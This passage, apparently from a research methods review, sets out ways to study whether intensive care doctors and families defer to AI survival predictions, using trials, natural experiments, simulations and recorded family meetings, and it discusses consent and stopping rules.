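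| Time to decision | Count the hours from the prediction to the decision | Less deliberation, or less delay |

Some evidence suggests that people can answer the threshold question separately from the factual one. Girard, Collinot and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare professionals interpersonal variability and determinants of medical decision thresholds*, surveyed 85 obstetricians, paediatricians and midwives at a Paris hospital about babies at risk of birth between 23 and 25 weeks. Respondents gave the chance of survival without severe complications below which they would consider active treatment impossible. The median was 15%, but five people said 0% and one said 70%. They also disagreed about the actual chance of such survival. For the youngest babies, a quarter put it at 1% or less and another quarter at 20% or more. The thresholds of these two groups did not differ detectably, although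 with only about 21 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate link between estimates and thresholds.

Researchers would need to ask the same person about the same patient each time. *When is it considered reasonable to start a risky and uncomfortable treatment* (Zink, Horvath and Stadlbauer, 2021) reports an online survey of 1,052 people, mostly Austrian health professionals. It found that 29% would accept a risky and uncomfortable treatment for themselves at a chance of survival of 33% or less, while 53% would accept it for a patient. But only clinicians involved in treatment decisions answered the question about patients, so the gap may partly reflect who was answering.

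Some people have no threshold to report. In a Japanese survey, *Can physicians’ judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, 41% of doctors and 34% of laypeople named no figure below which treatment would be futile, and many commented that it depended on the case. In an Australian study, *Intensive care doctors and nurses personal preferences for Intensive Care*, staff chose repeatedly between hypothetical situations that differed in the likelihood of death, loss of independence and burden on others. The researchers aimed to infer from these choices when people would no longer want treatment. Making so many choices would be too much to ask of an exhausted relative, but she could say whether she would continue at a 5% chance, then at 20%, and so on.

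To separate misunderstanding from disagreement, researchers should also ask relatives what they think the doctor believes. *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* reports answers to both questions. A doctor who turned to the patient's values instead of answering directly raised both the relatives' own estimates and their estimates of the doctor's view by 19 points, but left the gap between them unchanged.

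Deaths complicate any outcome measured in time. If a prediction led doctors to withdraw treatment sooner, patients would die sooner and leave intensive care earlier, which could look like greater efficiency. In *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*, Courtright, Singh and colleagues (2025) counted each death as a very long hospital stay, then checked whether counting it as a very short one changed the result. In a study of deference, some patients will die or wake up before anyone decides, so researchers should report those outcomes alongside the time to decision.

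### Recording the doctor's view before the number appears

Bruun and colleagues' procedure, in which people make an estimate, receive advice and then make a final estimate, would be easy to build into an electronic record. The doctor would enter an estimate and a plan, see the prediction, and then enter a final estimate and plan. The results would give the weight of advice for real patients and show whether the plan changed.

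However, the questions may themselves change care. Courtright and colleagues tested two electronic prompts in 17 intensive care units, across 3,500 admissions of seriously ill patients on ventilators. One asked staff to document the patient's likely functioning in six months. The other asked whether they had offered treatment focused on comfort and, if not, why not. With the second prompt, orders for comfort care came after 3.6 days, compared with 4.5 under usual care, and more patients went to a hospice. Neither change appeared when staff documented only a prognosis. The researchers examined 22 secondary outcomes, so one or two differences could be due to chance. Still, asking doctors for a plan seems more likely to change the care being studied than asking them for a prognosis.

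Randomising the questions as well as the prediction would reveal this effect. Half the doctors would answer the questions beforehand, and some doctors in each half would see the prediction. Those who answered the questions but saw no prediction would also give a second estimate, which would show how much estimates change when people simply think again. The pathology experiment on tumour cells lacked this comparison.

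### Randomising whether or when doctors see it

The best model for a bedside trial comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. For 4,681 children, a lottery determined whether the team could see the score or only a blank screen.

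When teams could see the score, children's later hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%. Teams investigated no more families overall and no more of the children with high scores, but they shifted investigations towards children more likely to come to harm. This suggests that they were combining the score with what they knew from the report. The effect on the study's overall index of harm was only just statistically significant, so the trial needs repeating. But it shows that researchers can randomise a live prediction in decisions with serious consequences.

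Several details of Grimon and Mills's trial would carry over to a hospital. The trial randomised households, and a child kept the same allocation if someone reported the family again. In an earlier trial elsewhere, families were randomised again with each new report, so those in the comparison group could later move into the group with scores. To prevent this, a hospital should keep a patient's allocation through transfers and readmissions. Grimon and Mills's social workers also knew that scores were missing at random. This matters because the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more needed treatments, and rated cases as harder, when the AI withheld a prediction. Teams in Grimon and Mills's trial recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Researchers in a hospital should compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not doctors looked at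 the score, because doctors who choose to look may differ from those who don't.

A trial like this can test for deference by checking whether doctors still respond to evidence that the tool lacks. Suppose an independent examiner grades each patient's reflexes, and doctors who see no prediction give estimates that average 20 points higher when the reflexes have improved. If that difference shrinks to 10 points among doctors who see the prediction, they are giving the tool about half the weight. If it disappears, the prediction has replaced their own assessment.

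Researchers could also randomise when doctors see the prediction, with some seeing it before they write a plan and others afterwards. Every doctor would eventually see it, which makes the trial easier to justify. Differences between the two groups' first plans would show the prediction's influence on those plans, but the trial could not show what doctors would have finally decided without the tool.

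To study moral deference, researchers need to separate a prediction from any suggestion about how to act on it. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges*, a trial about overdose risk, has a suitable design, which randomises 181 primary care practices to usual care, a flag for patients at elevated risk, or the flag plus prompts that ask the clinician to act or give a reason. Patients under usual care enter the study when an alert would have appeared, which keeps the groups comparable. An intensive care version could compare no prediction, a predicted chance of 10% in plain text, and the same prediction in red with a recommendation. If the last two groups believed the chance was the same but had different thresholds for acting on it, the presentation would have changed their values.

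### How many family meetings a trial would need

Suppose researchers randomise doctors, so that each one either always or never sees predictions. They want to detect a fall in decisions to continue treatment from 60% of family meetings to 50%, with an 80% chance of finding it and the usual 5% significance level. If every meeting were independent, each arm would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384 meetings.

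But meetings led by the same doctor are not independent, because some doctors favour continuing treatment more than others. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in decisions that lies between doctors. If it is 0.05 and each doctor leads 20 meetings, the required number rises by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

Each arm then needs about 749 meetings, or 38 doctors. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions.

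| Intraclass correlation | Meetings per doctor | Meetings per arm | Doctors per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 557 | 56 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 749 | 38 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 1,133 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 1,114 | 56 |

Following each doctor for twice as long reduces the number of doctors needed per arm by only nine, so recruiting more hospitals is usually better than extending the trial.

Randomising patients instead of doctors would avoid most of this penalty. However, the same doctor would see predictions for some patients and not others, and might apply what they learnt to everyone. This contamination would make the two groups more alike. In the example, it would cancel the benefit of randomising patients if it removed more than about 28% of the effect. Randomising doctors allows some contamination too, because colleagues discuss patients and hand them over. Randomising whole units prevents more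 of it, but there are far fewer units than doctors, and meetings within a unit may resemble each other.

Even 749 meetings per arm would be too few to show whether doctors were deferring. A fall to 50% might mean that they were, or that they had been too hopeful before. The most informative meetings are those in which bedside evidence contradicts the prediction. If these make up a fifth of the total, each arm has about 150 of them, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 17 percentage points.

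### Switching a prediction service on and off

A hospital that already plans to introduce a tool can do so one unit at a time, in random order, and compare the units that have it with those still waiting. An Australian trial, *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments*, used this stepped-wedge design to study the effect of notifying 14 hospital teams about older patients who might be near the end of life. It covered 4,268 patients and found no fall in admissions to intensive care.

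The random order matters because care changes over time for other reasons. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a tool that seemed to reduce deaths when researchers compared outcomes before and after its introduction. When they compared that change with the change in a control group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the tool had no effect.

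Delay can also leave researchers without a comparison group. This happened in the later Pennsylvania trial, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, where even the control group received messages naming high-risk patients.

Researchers could add a second test by switching the service off again, as happened in the British head injury units, and could also ask doctors for unaided forecasts afterwards. If these were worse than the forecasts doctors made before the tool arrived, doctors might have lost some of their own skill, as many oncologists fear. Patients who stay through the switch would belong to both periods, so the analysis should start with new admissions.

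### Patients just above and below an alert threshold

Many alerts fire at a fixed score, and patients just below that score are much like those just above it. A regression discontinuity design compares the two groups. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this design at Stanford, where the nurse and doctor received an alert when a patient's score on Epic's deterioration index reached 65. Among patients at the threshold, the alert reduced emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by an estimated 10.4 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points.

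The method fails if staff can influence which side of the threshold a patient's score falls on, or if the two groups differ in other ways. Gallo and colleagues found no unusual cluster of scores near 65 and no jump in age or other illnesses there. They also found no significant jump in outcomes at 65 when the software calculated scores without showing them to anyone. But when they added patients more than nine points from the threshold, the confidence interval for the main result included zero.

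This design is inexpensive because it uses ordinary hospital records, but it relies on patients near the threshold, and only about a tenth were within seven points of it. It also cannot measure effects far from the threshold, so a study of an alert set at a 30% risk of death could not show how doctors respond to a 90% risk. Because the Stanford alert prompted staff to meet and work through a checklist, the benefit can be attributed only to the alert, meeting and checklist together.

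To study deference, researchers would have to question doctors whose patients scored on either side of the alert threshold. If doctors' recommendations to withdraw treatment jumped at the threshold but their estimates of survival did not, the alert would probably be affecting their values or their sense of what the hospital expected. Researchers should use each patient's first score, because later scores may reflect care that the alert has already changed. Gallo and colleagues used the highest score of the stay and acknowledged that this could cause bias.

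### Accidental errors in child-welfare screening

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unplanned test of automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline workers who decide which reports about children to investigate. The workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and the software marked the riskiest cases as "mandatory", so workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

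Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked mandatory, but 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. If they had obeyed the label blindly, the rates would have been equal, so they were using other information. The 57% is above the overall rate of about 45%, but we cannot tell how much of that difference the label caused, because the wrongly marked families may have been just below the cut-off.

Comparing families with the same correct score is more informative. Among those who should have been marked mandatory, workers investigated about the same share whatever score the screen displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and clearly corrected for these only among the highest scores. Hotline workers may reasonably consider a missed case of abuse worse than an unnecessary visit. But if intensive care doctors showed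 the same pattern, they would catch falsely hopeful predictions and miss falsely bleak ones, which are more likely to lead to a patient's death.

The fault did not occur at random, so affected families may have differed from others. The workers were also unusually well protected from being misled by it, because they could look up the correct records, had heard or read the allegation, and had learnt the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff who started work after the tool arrived would do as well. A hospital could run the same analysis after finding a fault in a mortality score, but it would have to correct the fault at once rather than leave it running to collect more data.

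### False predictions and simulated families

Planting errors deliberately would give much clearer evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that a randomised field trial of this would not be ethically feasible, and the objection is even stronger in intensive care. A falsely low figure, such as 10%, could lead a team to withdraw a ventilator from someone who would have recovered, and a falsely high one, such as 60%, could prolong a dying patient's suffering. The patient cannot consent and gains nothing, and the doctor would unknowingly mislead the family. Correcting the figure before the decision would not solve the problem, because the first number could still influence the doctor's estimate.

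Hiding a genuine prediction is ethically different from showing a false one if nobody knows whether seeing the prediction helps patients. Researchers might also vary the prediction honestly if a hospital has two models that perform equally well. The models will sometimes give the same patient different predictions, and a lottery could determine which one the doctor sees. An ethics committee might reasonably ask why the doctor should not see both.

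To study outright errors, researchers can use simulated patients and actors. *Physician Self-assessment of Shared Decision-making in Simulated Intensive Care Unit Family Meetings* (Vasher, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that used this method. In the trial, 116 intensive care doctors read the notes of an invented 81-year-old man with an estimated 88% risk of death, then met an actor playing his daughter. Researchers recorded the meetings, and two doctors who did not know which group each participant was in rated the transcripts.

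A study of deference could give some doctors a correct prediction and others a false one that the patient's notes contradict. Researchers would then record whether the doctors notice the error, what they tell the daughter and which options they leave out. The actor playing the daughter would need new instructions, because in the original trial she accepted whatever the doctor recommended, so researchers couldn't observe how doctors respond to disagreement. She could instead object once, in the same words each time, and researchers could compare how doctors reply when a prediction supports their recommendation and when they have no prediction.

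Doctors' own accounts would not be enough to measure deference. When 76 of the doctors reread their transcripts more than a year later, 61 said they had conveyed the risk of death, but the independent raters agreed in only 42 of those cases. Some doctors had just said that the patient was "very, very sick".

These experiments involve some deception, such as Bruun and colleagues' false statement about who had given the advice, but it cannot harm a patient, and researchers can explain it afterwards. Their weakness is that the doctor knows nobody will die. They also leave out fear of blame, lack of sleep and weeks of acquaintance with a family. If doctors ignore obvious errors in a simulation, that is good reason to worry about real wards, but catching the errors there is weaker evidence that doctors would catch them on a real ward.

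### Consent and stopping rules

Ethics boards have sometimes let trials of predictions and prompts proceed without individual consent. According to Manz and colleagues, the board for the Pennsylvania cancer trial waived consent because the study evaluated a health system's own initiative and posed minimal risk. Courtright and colleagues' trial also had a waiver, which PulmCCM's *Atrium Health and UPenn test pressuring doctors to offer more comfort care* criticised, arguing that the prompts pressured doctors. A waiver seems easier to defend for a reminder to hold a conversation than for a prediction that might sway a decision to withdraw a ventilator.

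In experiments on decisions about life support, asking the surrogate for consent is safer. *Protocol for a randomized trial of a scalable, interactive tool* (Olszewski, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in a planned trial of a family support website for 370 critically ill patients. Surrogates consent for the patient, and patients who regain capacity decide for themselves whether to stay in the study. The trial excludes patients whose families have already decided to withdraw life support. Requiring consent could bias the results, because families who agree may be more trusting than those who refuse. Telling families that the study is about deference could also make them more likely to object. Researchers could say beforehand that they are comparing ways of giving information to doctors, and explain the rest later.

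Olszewski and colleagues' trial also has an independent safety board. In a trial of predictions, such a board would struggle to interpret a difference in deaths. If more patients died when their doctors saw predictions, the doctors might have given up on people who would have recovered, or fewer people might have received treatment they would have refused.

Expert review of the deaths could help a board decide when to pause the trial. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, experts assessed 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. In 227 cases (16%), every expert thought the patient had had at least a 1% chance of recovery. A board could track the share of such deaths in each arm, using reviewers who do not know which doctors saw predictions, and pause the trial if the difference exceeded a preset limit. This check would be imperfect, because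 the experts disagreed in nearly half the cases about whether the chance of recovery reached 1%, and they may share the treating doctors' pessimism. The board should also halt the display of predictions immediately if a software fault is found to have made them wrong, however useful the resulting data might be.

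## Interviews, observation and recorded family meetings

A trial can show that doctors who saw a prediction withdrew treatment sooner, but not how the prediction came up in the family meeting or why a daughter stopped objecting. Interviews, observation and recordings can provide some of this information and also uncover uses of a prediction that no trial was designed to measure.

### Interviews about a mortality model

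Cagliero, Deuitch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people (designers, clinicians, administrators and patients) about a mortality model that prompts advance care planning. They looked for decisions about the model on which these groups disagreed, because ethical problems seem most likely where people's values conflict. They found five such disagreements. One was about who should receive the prediction, and another was about whether to shield early research from outside pressure, such as news coverage, until it was complete. Char reports in *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI* that patients and designers also differed over what to do when a prediction is right but a planning conversation would be inappropriate.

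The most disturbing finding was a request to use the model in a way its designers had not intended. One interviewee had been asked whether it could identify patients with 24 hours or less to live. The people asking wanted to keep these patients under observation without admitting them, so that their deaths would not be counted. A trial that counted planning conversations would probably have missed this. The design team later made it a priority to explain that they had evaluated the predictions only for identifying patients who needed care planning.

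Seventeen people in four groups can reveal a range of concerns but not how common each one is. Interviews also can't reliably show whether anyone deferred, because a doctor may not notice that they have stopped comparing the prediction with their own assessment, or may be embarrassed to admit it. Interviews are better at revealing motives and worries, such as the relief from distress that clinicians described to Krishnamurthy and colleagues and the common fear of over-reliance.

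### Watching a ward

In 2023, hospitals in eastern Denmark began a randomised trial of an algorithm that predicts one-year survival for patients with acute coronary disease, usually a heart attack. Cardiologists can see the prediction in the electronic record for some patients but not for others. *Personlige prognoser* (Gjødsbøl and Svendsen, 2026) combines this trial with fieldwork. Gjødsbøl spent about 55 hours over eight days with five cardiologists, mostly with one referred to as Hans.

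One of Hans's patients was a man in his fifties whose heart had stopped several times in the ambulance. The algorithm put him in the group with the best survival. Hans was not surprised, because the algorithm had no record of the cardiac arrests. He judged the man's chances to be worse than average. A cardiologist at another hospital described a Romanian patient in a life-threatening condition who was also put in the best group, apparently because he had no Danish medical history.

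These doctors did not defer, but both errors made the outlook seem too good, and the patients were plainly very ill. A prediction that was too bleak would be harder to spot in someone who already looks ill. Hans also knew the algorithm unusually well, so his colleagues might have missed the same mistake.

All the cardiologists Gjødsbøl interviewed were enthusiastic about the algorithm, and Gjødsbøl learned why they found it hard to use only by watching them work. One of them, Hans, told a 65-year-old man awaiting a heart procedure that they would take one day at a time. Hans had to keep him alive for the next few days and then transfer him to his local hospital, so the man's chance of surviving a year had little bearing on the day's decisions. If the Danish trial finds no benefit, a plausible explanation would be that the predictions had little bearing on decisions like these, which survival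 figures could not show.

Gjødsbøl also heard doctors make a moral judgement openly. At a morning conference, they agreed not to treat a 90-year-old woman aggressively, and one summed up the decision as quality of life over prognosis. It would be useful to know whether staff say such things less often once they can see a prediction, but Gjødsbøl's ward visits started only in the autumn the tool arrived. A study of deference should begin several weeks before the tool arrives. Observers should note who offers a forecast, what reasons staff give for limiting treatment and who disagrees. They should return when the tool is new and again some months later, and include nights, when junior doctors may have nobody else to consult. They can also notice treatment that staff quietly fail to start, and ask why on the same day.

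### What researchers have found in recorded meetings

For *How doctors actually (do not) involve families in decisions* (2021), Akkermans, Lamerichs and colleagues recorded 101 conversations about 36 patients in neonatal, children's and adult intensive care in Amsterdam. For each patient, they recorded every conversation from the first doubts about continuing treatment until the final decision. They identified eight ways doctors involved families or kept them out. The shares below are out of 177 coded instances.

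| What the doctor did | Share |
|---|---|
| Announced a decision that the team had made or would make | 44% |
| Proposed a decision | 17% |
| Said that doctors and family should decide together | 11% |
| Asked for the family's opinion on the decision | 8% |
| Said that the team needed the family's input | 7% |
| Said that the decision was a medical responsibility | 7% |
| Asked about the patient's wishes and life | 3% |
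| Asked for the family's consent | 3% |

Doctors who know they are being recorded presumably try to involve families more, so the real share of announcements may be higher. Families most often replied with a murmur such as "Mm mm" or a brief confirmation. Akkermans and colleagues could not tell from these replies whether families had understood, let alone agreed. When doctors did ask for their views, families often gave them.

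The study was not about algorithms, but it shows why researchers need recordings of the same doctors working without a prediction tool. If they recorded meetings only after a hospital had introduced one, they would hear many families murmur their agreement and might attribute this to the tool.

American studies have coded how clinicians discuss prognosis with families. *Variability of Prognostic Communication in Critically Ill Neurologic Patients* sorts 43 meetings at seven centres by how the clinician handled prognosis. In 21%, clinicians recommended treatment without discussing values, and in another 23% they gave the prognosis and discussed nothing further. *Characteristics of Prognostic Statements During Family Conferences of Critically Ill Children* (Gupta, October and Wolfe, 2023) examines 72 discussions in children's intensive care in which families had to make a critical decision.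 In 32 of them, clinicians never both gave a prognosis and explained what it meant. When they did discuss prognosis, they talked about prolonged care, new medical equipment or death.

Doctors may also leave the chance of survival out of a family meeting. *Family Conferences in the ICU Infrequently Address The Patient's Prognosis for Survival* (Hoffman, 2007) summarises a study by White and colleagues in which a third of conferences never mentioned it, though more than 85% mentioned the patient's future functioning or quality of life. A prediction could easily influence such a meeting without anyone saying the number aloud, so researchers should check the electronic record to see whether the doctor opened the score beforehand.

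### A coding scheme for predictions

Counting statements shows what people talked about, while conversation analysis examines what people do with each remark, given what came just before it. *Engaging Terminally Ill Patients in End of Life Talk* describes it as studying how people act through words, gestures and gaze, and how the conversation unfolds differently when they do the same thing in another way. *Initiating Prognostic Talk During Hospice Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* uses it to study how staff raise a patient's prognosis and how colleagues respond.

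Other studies offer categories that could be adapted. *Decision-making ethics in regards to life-sustaining interventions* examines 43 conversations about resuscitation for moments when doctors mentioned what other patients decide. Displaying colleagues' likely choices might create similar pressure. *The Basis of Patient Resistance to Opportunistic Discussions About Weight* identifies 45 instances of explicit resistance in 237 recordings of family doctors advising patients to lose weight. Patients resisted by treating the advice as irrelevant or redundant. By this definition, a daughter who responds to a prediction by saying "those are other people" is resisting it, even if she never calls it wrong.

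The scheme below applies these ideas to the daughter whose father is unconscious on a ventilator and has a predicted 10% chance of living at home again. All the lines are invented.

| What to code | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who introduces the number | Doctor, nurse, relative, nobody | Daughter: "The nurse mentioned a score. What is it?" |
| Where it comes in relation to the patient's values | Before, after, values never discussed | Doctor: "It's about 10%. What would he have said to that?" |
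| Whether anyone questions it | Disputes the figure, disputes its relevance, asks how it works, nobody | Daughter: "Does it know he moved his hand today?" |
| What follows a challenge | Doctor answers it, repeats the number or moves on; relative drops it | Doctor: "I understand, but it comes from thousands of patients." |
| Whether it is the reason for the decision | Only reason, one of several, not a reason | Doctor: "At 10%, we have to stop." |

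The doctor's reply about thousands of patients is true but does not answer the question. A real answer would be "No, it only uses the day he arrived, so I'd put his chances a little higher." The last example leaves out the decision threshold, so a family that accepted it might be deferring on a moral question without realising there was one.

The order in which the prediction and the patient's values come up is harder to interpret. A daughter who hears a prediction of 10% first may describe her father's wishes in a way that fits it, but if she describes them first, she does so without knowing what he faces. Coders should record the order without assuming that either one is better.

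Two people should code each meeting independently, and simple agreement between them is a poor test when challenges are rare. Suppose each coder marks a challenge in 10% of meetings, purely at random. They will still agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of meetings. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the coders actually agreed in 90% of meetings, κ would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is mediocre. They would need clearer definitions before anyone relied on their counts.

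### One sentence, three meanings

Suppose a patient's daughter says, "Well, if that's what the computer says, we should stop." A researcher coding the transcript would mark the prediction as the reason for the decision, but the remark could mean different things.

A daughter may have been describing how her father moved his hand. Once the doctor gives the figure, she asks what happens next and never mentions the movement again. This looks like factual deference, because she seems to have accepted the figure in place of what she saw.

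She may instead have decided the night before. Earlier in the meeting she explained that her father had dreaded dependence, and that she and her brother had agreed to let him go. The doctor mentioned the 10% only at the end. If so, her sentence was a polite way to close the discussion without saying that she had chosen her father's death. She might have said much the same about a scan or the consultant's opinion.

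In a third version, she has already questioned the figure twice, and the doctor has repeated it each time. She pauses for several seconds before she says the sentence. She may be complying outwardly while still thinking her father has a 40% chance.

The earlier exchanges make one reading more likely than the others, but they don't prove it. The daughter in the first version may have been thinking about her father's wishes all along without mentioning them, and researchers would have to ask her to find out.

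### Interviews that use the recording

It is best to interview a doctor within a day or two of the meeting. The interviewer can play the few minutes of the recording around the prediction and ask what the doctor was thinking, before asking anything about the tool. Later, the interviewer can ask separately about the doctor's estimate and the threshold for acting on it, and ask what finding at the bedside would have changed the recommendation.

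A recording helps people remember what they said, but not necessarily why. When they hear themselves cite a number, they may invent a reason for citing it. In the simulated family meetings described earlier, some doctors overrated how clear they had been, even after rereading the transcripts. Answers are more convincing if they match an estimate the person wrote down privately before the meeting.

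Relatives need more time, and probably more than one interview. Moale and colleagues interviewed 22 surrogates a median of 26 days after the patient's tracheostomy, and 17 in a second round at 114 days. A second interview could show whether a daughter who first said she decided because of the prediction later gives her father's wishes as the reason. Either account could be inaccurate, because shock can distort an early answer, and grief and hindsight can later reshape her memory.

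Asking a doctor "Would you have continued if the tool had shown 40%?" is a good test of deference. The same question is cruel to a daughter whose father has died, since it suggests that she may have ended his life because of a number. It is better to ask her what helped her decide and whether there was anything she wanted to say but did not. Researchers can get the answer to the hypothetical question from what she said privately before the decision.

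### Finding families who disagreed

The families who are hardest to recruit may be the most important to study. In *Prevalence and predictors of shared decision-making in goals-of-care clinician-family meetings*, intensive care staff told researchers which meetings were coming up, and the analysis excluded meetings that discussed neither prognosis nor goals. This made sense for studying shared decisions, but a study of deference that did the same would miss a doctor who accepted a bleak score and never raised the options.

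Moale and colleagues asked the patient's physician for permission before approaching a family. A physician in the middle of a dispute might refuse, possibly out of sincere concern that the family already had enough to cope with. Many eligible families also go unrecorded. A Seattle study summarised in the National Clinical Guideline Centre's *Care of dying adults in the last days of life* (2015) had 111 eligible families. It included 227 relatives, an average of 4.5 per conference, which implies that only about 50 conferences were recorded.

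Recording conversations from when doubts first arise, as the Amsterdam team did, captures much more disagreement. Family and staff were in conflict in 29 of the 101 conversations the team recorded, involving 20 of the 36 patients. Researchers could also use hospital records to list every patient with a bleak prediction, then seek out families who requested a second opinion or an ethics consultation. Families who refuse to be recorded might still agree to an interview.

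Language affects both who takes part and what their words mean. Ray and colleagues interviewed only English speakers, and even among them, only 43 of the 82 relatives approached completed an interview, though 60 consented. Moale and colleagues set minimum shares of 20% for rural participants and for Black or multiracial participants, and a study of deference could set one for families who need an interpreter. An interpreter might turn "a 10% chance" into "a small chance", so researchers should record and analyse both languages. The Swiss researchers who studied conversations about resuscitation published their original French transcripts alongside the translations, so readers can check them.

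Silence can express respect, confusion or fear. To reduce the risk of misreading it, researchers can compare a relative's response to the prediction with the same person's response to other news in the meeting. If a son says little throughout, his silence after the prediction is weak evidence of how it affected him. Coders can also work without knowing a family's background, as Ray and colleagues' coders did, though they might then misread a form of politeness that someone from the same community would recognise. A relative with experience of such decisions could help coders interpret these responses. Moale and colleagues had one on their team and revised their findings after asking participants for comments.

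### Consent and distress

Legal requirements may be minimal. The Amsterdam review board waived approval for the recordings, and Danish law did not require formal ethical approval for Gjødsbøl's fieldwork. A study that asks relatives whether they really agreed to a death needs stricter safeguards.

In Amsterdam, one representative gave consent for the whole family, and the attending doctor sometimes asked for it. Both arrangements are risky when a study is about disagreement. A brother who opposes the decision may not want his sister to consent for him, and a wife who fears that complaints will harm her husband's care may not feel free to refuse his doctor. Someone outside the treating team should ask everyone who will attend the meeting for their own consent.

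People who consent before a meeting also don't yet know what they will say in it. In *Conversations About End-of-Life Decisions in Neonatology*, a German study of parents and doctors, parents gave written consent in advance, the researchers asked everyone again just before recording, and participants could withdraw even after the conversation. It would be reasonable to ask the family again some days later, when they know what the recording contains.

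*Engaging Terminally Ill Patients in End of Life Talk* describes how hospice researchers consulted patients and carers about recruiting without coercion, and offered participants the chance to watch or listen to their own recording. Some bereaved relatives may treasure the recording of a last meeting, but others may hear themselves agreeing to something they now regret. Fifteen of the 43 patients in Ray and colleagues' study died in hospital, so any similar study will include many people in early grief. Interviewers should let relatives choose the date, skip the recording or stop altogether, and should have bereavement support ready.

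The study may also uncover something the family doesn't know, such as a score that nobody mentioned or one that was later found to be wrong. Before the study begins, researchers and the hospital should agree on who will tell the family, so that an interviewer doesn't have to decide this while interviewing a bereaved relative.

### Joining recordings to an experiment

Recordings would add most to a trial that randomises whether doctors see a prediction, because the group without it would show how often families murmur assent anyway. The sample size calculated earlier for one plausible design was 749 meetings in each group. If meetings averaged 32 minutes, as they did in Seattle, the trial would produce about 800 hours of talk. Researchers could apply the short coding scheme to every meeting and reserve conversation analysis for perhaps 40 per group. Most of these should be meetings in which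 bedside evidence contradicted the prediction, or in which a relative's private view differed from what they said aloud.

Coders would quickly guess the trial group from any mention of a score, so an assistant could blank these out before others judged how much the family spoke and whether anyone discussed the patient's values. The interviews could also interfere with the trial, because a doctor who has just listened to a dismissive reply may handle the next family better. Interviewing a random subset of doctors in both groups would show whether this happens.

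Researchers can then use each kind of data to correct the others. Suppose the daughter's private answers favour continuing treatment both before and after the meeting. On the recording, she asks whether the tool takes his hand into account, the doctor repeats the 10%, and she agrees to stop. Her answers alone would suggest that the prediction had no effect on her, and the recording alone that it had convinced her. Together, they indicate that she gave in without being convinced. An interview could then establish whether the number, the doctor or exhaustion made her give in.
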